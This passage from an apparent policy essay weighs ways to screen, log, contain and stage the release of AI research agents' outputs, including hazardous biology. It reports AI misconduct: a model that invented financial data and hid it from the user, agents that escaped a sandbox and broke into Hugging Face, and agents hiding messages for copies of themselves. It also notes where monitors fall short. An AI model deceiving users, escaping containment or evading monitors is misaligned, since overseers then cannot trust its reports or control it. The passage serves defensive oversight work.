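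Health researchers already work under a looser version of this rule. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes trusted research environments, where approved users send their code to confidential records instead of taking copies away, and only results that pass a risk check can leave. OpenSAFELY in England and the National COVID Cohort Collaborative in the United States work this way. The checkers mainly look for results that could identify someone, such as a table cell that counts only two patients. They can withhold every count below a fixed minimum, but they also have to take earlier tables into account, because subtracting one harmless total from another may reveal a single person.

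The US Census Bureau runs similar centres for its confidential records, and its staff review results before release. Researchers swear a lifelong oath to protect the data, and a wrongful disclosure can bring up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. The rules allow for some dishonesty, but they assume that researchers have been vetted by an institution, have something to lose and mostly disclose things by accident. A checker looking for small counts would be unlikely to notice a researcher deliberately hiding data in some other form. Operators who copied these environments for an AI agent could reproduce the isolation and the output check, but the oath and the threat of prison would do little to deter the agent.

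Bloomfield and colleagues would forbid anyone to export the weights of a model trained on highly hazardous data, and a similar rule would also suit research agents. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and nobody can read them the way an expert reads a paper. Operators could refuse to release any kind of output that reviewers cannot read, including weights and compiled programs. That would rule out a good deal of machine learning research, where the trained model is often what other researchers want.

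### Releasing someone else's version

A second team, human or AI, can take the agent's claim, reproduce the result and publish its own paper and code, so that nothing the agent wrote leaves the environment. This goes further than rewording the agent's text because it also removes unneeded code and replaces the agent's account of what the result is for. It does not help if the claim itself is hazardous.

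Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, check AI-produced results by freezing the list of claims before running any tool, so that nobody can swap a claim for an easier one. Each tool then works from the frozen wording and never from another tool's code. In a release review, the second team could receive only the frozen list from the agent, since a few sentences have much less room for a hidden message than a paper does.

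Eigner and colleagues tried the method on two short mathematical claims. One was that the largest value of *xe*⁻ˣ, for *x* of zero or more, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/*e*, or about 0.3679, so the tools refuted the claim as an exact statement and proved it as a rounded one. The three tools took about a minute and a half in total. But the same AI wrote the input for all three, so it could have misread a claim the same way each time. They have not measured how often their method catches errors.

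Reproducing real research is much harder. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that reran published biomedical notebooks, which are files that combine code with its results. The researchers could install the required software for 10,388 notebooks. Of these, only 1,203 ran without error, and 879 of those (8.5% of the 10,388) gave the original result. Those researchers had the original code, whereas a second team that starts from a short claim has to write its own. The second team also needs to be nearly as capable as the agent. If the agent is the strongest model available, a failure to reproduce its work might only mean that the second team was not capable enough. A copy of the agent would be as capable, but it would not be independent.

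### Records that the agent did not write

Reviewers can learn a lot from how an agent produced a result, but less from the agent's own account of it. In September 2026 OpenAI described a model that left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. OpenAI added that models often followed such instructions to hide mistakes. A laboratory notebook kept by that model might have looked complete even if it contained invented data.

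Brueckner and colleagues built a research assistant with two records. The agent writes a notebook about its reasoning, while the application logs every action, along with a digital fingerprint of each file the agent touches. The agent has no tool that can write to this log. OpenAI made a related recommendation on 29 September, that developers keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can overwrite, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express.

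Reviewers could use such a log to see which experiments an agent left out of its paper, but not why. The log Brueckner and colleagues built also omits the software environment, so anyone who wants that information still depends on files the agent wrote. Brueckner and colleagues tested their own product, and they tested the quality of its research, so their results are not evidence that the log would expose a dishonest agent. The reasoning behind the design is still sound, and operators who rely on working notes to interpret a paper should compare them with a log of this kind.

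### Vetted readers and staged release

Operators can also let some people read an output before others. Bloomfield and colleagues propose five tiers for newly created data about pathogens. The lowest, BDL-0, covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. Each higher tier covers data that could teach an AI model something more dangerous, from general patterns in viral genomes at BDL-1 to the traits that make a virus worse than its known natural forms at BDL-4. Access controls, which become stricter with each tier, include identity checks, download limits and software that detects unusual activity. The most sensitive data would stay inside trusted research environments.

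The tiers protect data only if someone has assigned it to the right tier. A hazardous method under a dull title could end up in BDL-0 for the same reason it got past the screener. To avoid this, operators could restrict everything the agent writes on a subject for the first few months, whatever the screener's verdict, and widen access as more people read it.

Adding readers raises both the chance that someone notices a hazard and the chance that someone leaks it. The table uses invented probabilities for each reader, a 5% chance of noticing the hazard and a 0.1% chance of leaking it, and treats readers as independent.

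| Vetted readers | Chance that someone notices | Chance that someone leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 1% |
| 100 | 99% | 10% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 63% |

These figures give little reason to go beyond a hundred readers before deciding on full release. Real readers with similar training would overlook many of the same things, and even a thousand might miss a well-hidden message. Access agreements should also cover which AI systems may read the paper, since the message could be meant for a copy of the agent.

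Vetting takes staff time, and it probably favours researchers at well-known institutions. It also slows the corrections that come from having many readers.

### Leaving hazardous subjects out

An agent that knows little about a hazardous subject has less to hide. In 2025 researchers from Oxford, the nonprofit EleutherAI and AISI trained language models from scratch after removing material that might help someone create a biological threat. A list of blocked terms followed by a trained classifier removed 8–9% of the data, according to the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on standard tests. They also resisted later training on up to 25,000 papers about subjects such as virology, and the researchers rated this protection more than ten times as effective as earlier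 methods.

However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. For a contained research agent, operators would therefore have to filter the stored library as well as the training data. The models were also small, at about seven billion parameters, and the tests measured what they knew. A strong research agent might work out some of the missing knowledge.

Filtering training data looks less secure in open biological models, which learn from data such as genetic sequences. It does weaken them at first, and Bloomfield and colleagues cite two models, ESM3 and Evo 2, that did worse on tasks involving viruses after their developers left out viral data. But Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that developers cannot rely on filtering alone, because coding agents make it easier for outsiders to restore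 what was removed. This is less of a worry for an agent whose operators control both its data and its training.

The main drawback is that a filtered agent would be of little help with vaccines or antiviral drugs. It would also be more likely to include a hazard unknowingly and less able to warn anyone about one. The screener therefore needs to be a different model that has the knowledge the agent lacks.

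Operators can also restrict the agent's assignments. If this cut the share of hazardous outputs from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, a screener that missed 5% of them would pass an average of 0.005 hazardous outputs for every 10,000 outputs screened, compared with 0.5 before. The operators would need the agent's action log to confirm that it had kept to its assignments.

### Barriers after release

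Many people who wanted to make a hazardous biological design would have to order DNA, so suppliers can stop some of what a release review misses. On 5 November 2026 the US government issued a national policy on screening these orders. It requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from government-approved suppliers (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*), who must verify their customers' identities and check what they order. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days.

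The new US DNA screening policy, which covers federal grantees, replaces a looser one. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* had also made the choice of supplier a condition of federal research funding, but the executive order of May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace it. Gammack, whose own company supplies DNA, says in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening of other customers' orders is still largely an honour system, and that a provider that skips the checks may win the order. A Senate bill from January 2026 would make screening compulsory for suppliers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. NTI, in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, also looks to Congress to cover the remaining buyers. US law does not bind foreign suppliers,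 but Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks many might adopt screening to keep access to the American market.

Biosecurity experts gave the November policy qualified support, according to 王. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to carry it out. Kevin Esvelt noted that the policy exempts very short sequences. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that it does not cover benchtop machines already in laboratories, and that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering any. She would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help regardless of an outbreak's source.

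DNA screening by suppliers would add most to a release review if the two checks missed different hazardous designs. If the release screener missed 5% of hazardous designs and suppliers missed 20% of those, only 1% would get past both. But a design unlike anything on existing lists could escape both checks for the same reason. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reports that a federal screening standard was due to shift on 13 October from checking what a sequence resembles to checking what it does, which should help, but that the promised guidance had not appeared by 2 October.

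Dangerous software has no equivalent barrier, and neither does a method that needs only ordinary materials and equipment. Defenders can fix a software weakness once they know about it, but they get no warning when a program's purpose is hidden. Operators should therefore be stricter about releasing code than similarly dangerous biological designs.

### Containment and checks inside the model

Release rules don't help if the agent can send its work out another way. OpenAI cuts its frontier training off from the live internet and now has teams of its strongest models continually try to get out or to contact agents they should be isolated from. In November 2026, it also introduced Control Room. Whenever a research job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). Output ends within 35 seconds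 of an order to stop. If Control Room fails, every job loses access to model output.

A release review could use the same default, so that nothing leaves while the screener is down or returns no verdict. At Lermen's rate of 1,000 tokens a second, an agent could write a long paper in 35 seconds, but the paper would still be inside the environment. OpenAI has not disclosed how often it has used Control Room to stop a job or how many of those stops were false alarms, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*.

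The tighter security OpenAI uses to contain its models brought significant costs and delays to its research, and monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing that the monitored models use, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). After a model reached the internet on 20 September, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. An OpenAI security engineer quoted in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) said isolation is hard partly because thousands of researchers build and modify the training environments, which need many different tools and resources. These measures confine the model but do not include a check of what a finished paper contains.

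Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity while it writes. In principle, this could reveal that an agent recognises a method as dangerous while describing it as routine, which the text alone would not show. OpenAI uses probes of internal activity as the first layer of its monitoring, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. When OpenAI replayed the July incident, the full system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This result is encouraging, but the developers already knew about the incident they were testing for.

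Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says interpretability tools are becoming more necessary because models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Lindsey's team at Anthropic has turned from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier (Smith, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Anthropic's tools for translating internal activity into text already support monitors that it runs in production, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A release review could reasonably send a paper to an expert because such a tool raised a warning, but it should not release a paper because the tool found nothing.

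### Weighing restriction against lost research

Whether a rule is worth its cost depends mainly on the field. Let *V* be the value of an average output, *H* the harm from an average miss and *q* the chance that an output is a miss. A rule that sacrifices a share *s* of the value and prevents a share *r* of the harm is worth adopting if

*r* × *q* × *H* > *s* × *V*

With one hazardous output in 1,000 and a 5% miss rate, *q* is one in 20,000. A rule that sacrificed a tenth of the outputs' value and prevented half the harm would be worthwhile if an average miss did more than 4,000 times as much harm as an average output did good. That is plausible for research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. If only one output in 100,000 were hazardous, the threshold would be 400,000 times, and in most of mathematics the harm would be far below that. A single strict rule for everything the agent writes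 would therefore waste a lot of good research.

Rules based on the average paper work poorly for warnings, though. A paper about a weakness in a vaccine or in widely used software may be both hazardous and urgently needed. Supporters of full publication made this argument about the bird flu papers. Operators could let the agent send a short warning in a fixed form to a few named experts, who could then ask to see the details inside the environment. The form would limit what the agent could hide, but the experts would have very little evidence for deciding which warnings to pursue.

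Bloomfield and colleagues would lift their restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a large outbreak, because sharing data quickly can do a great deal of good during an outbreak. Operators could make the same exception for an agent's papers. They should base it on outside evidence of an emergency, since an agent that wanted to release hazardous work would have a strong incentive to call it urgent.
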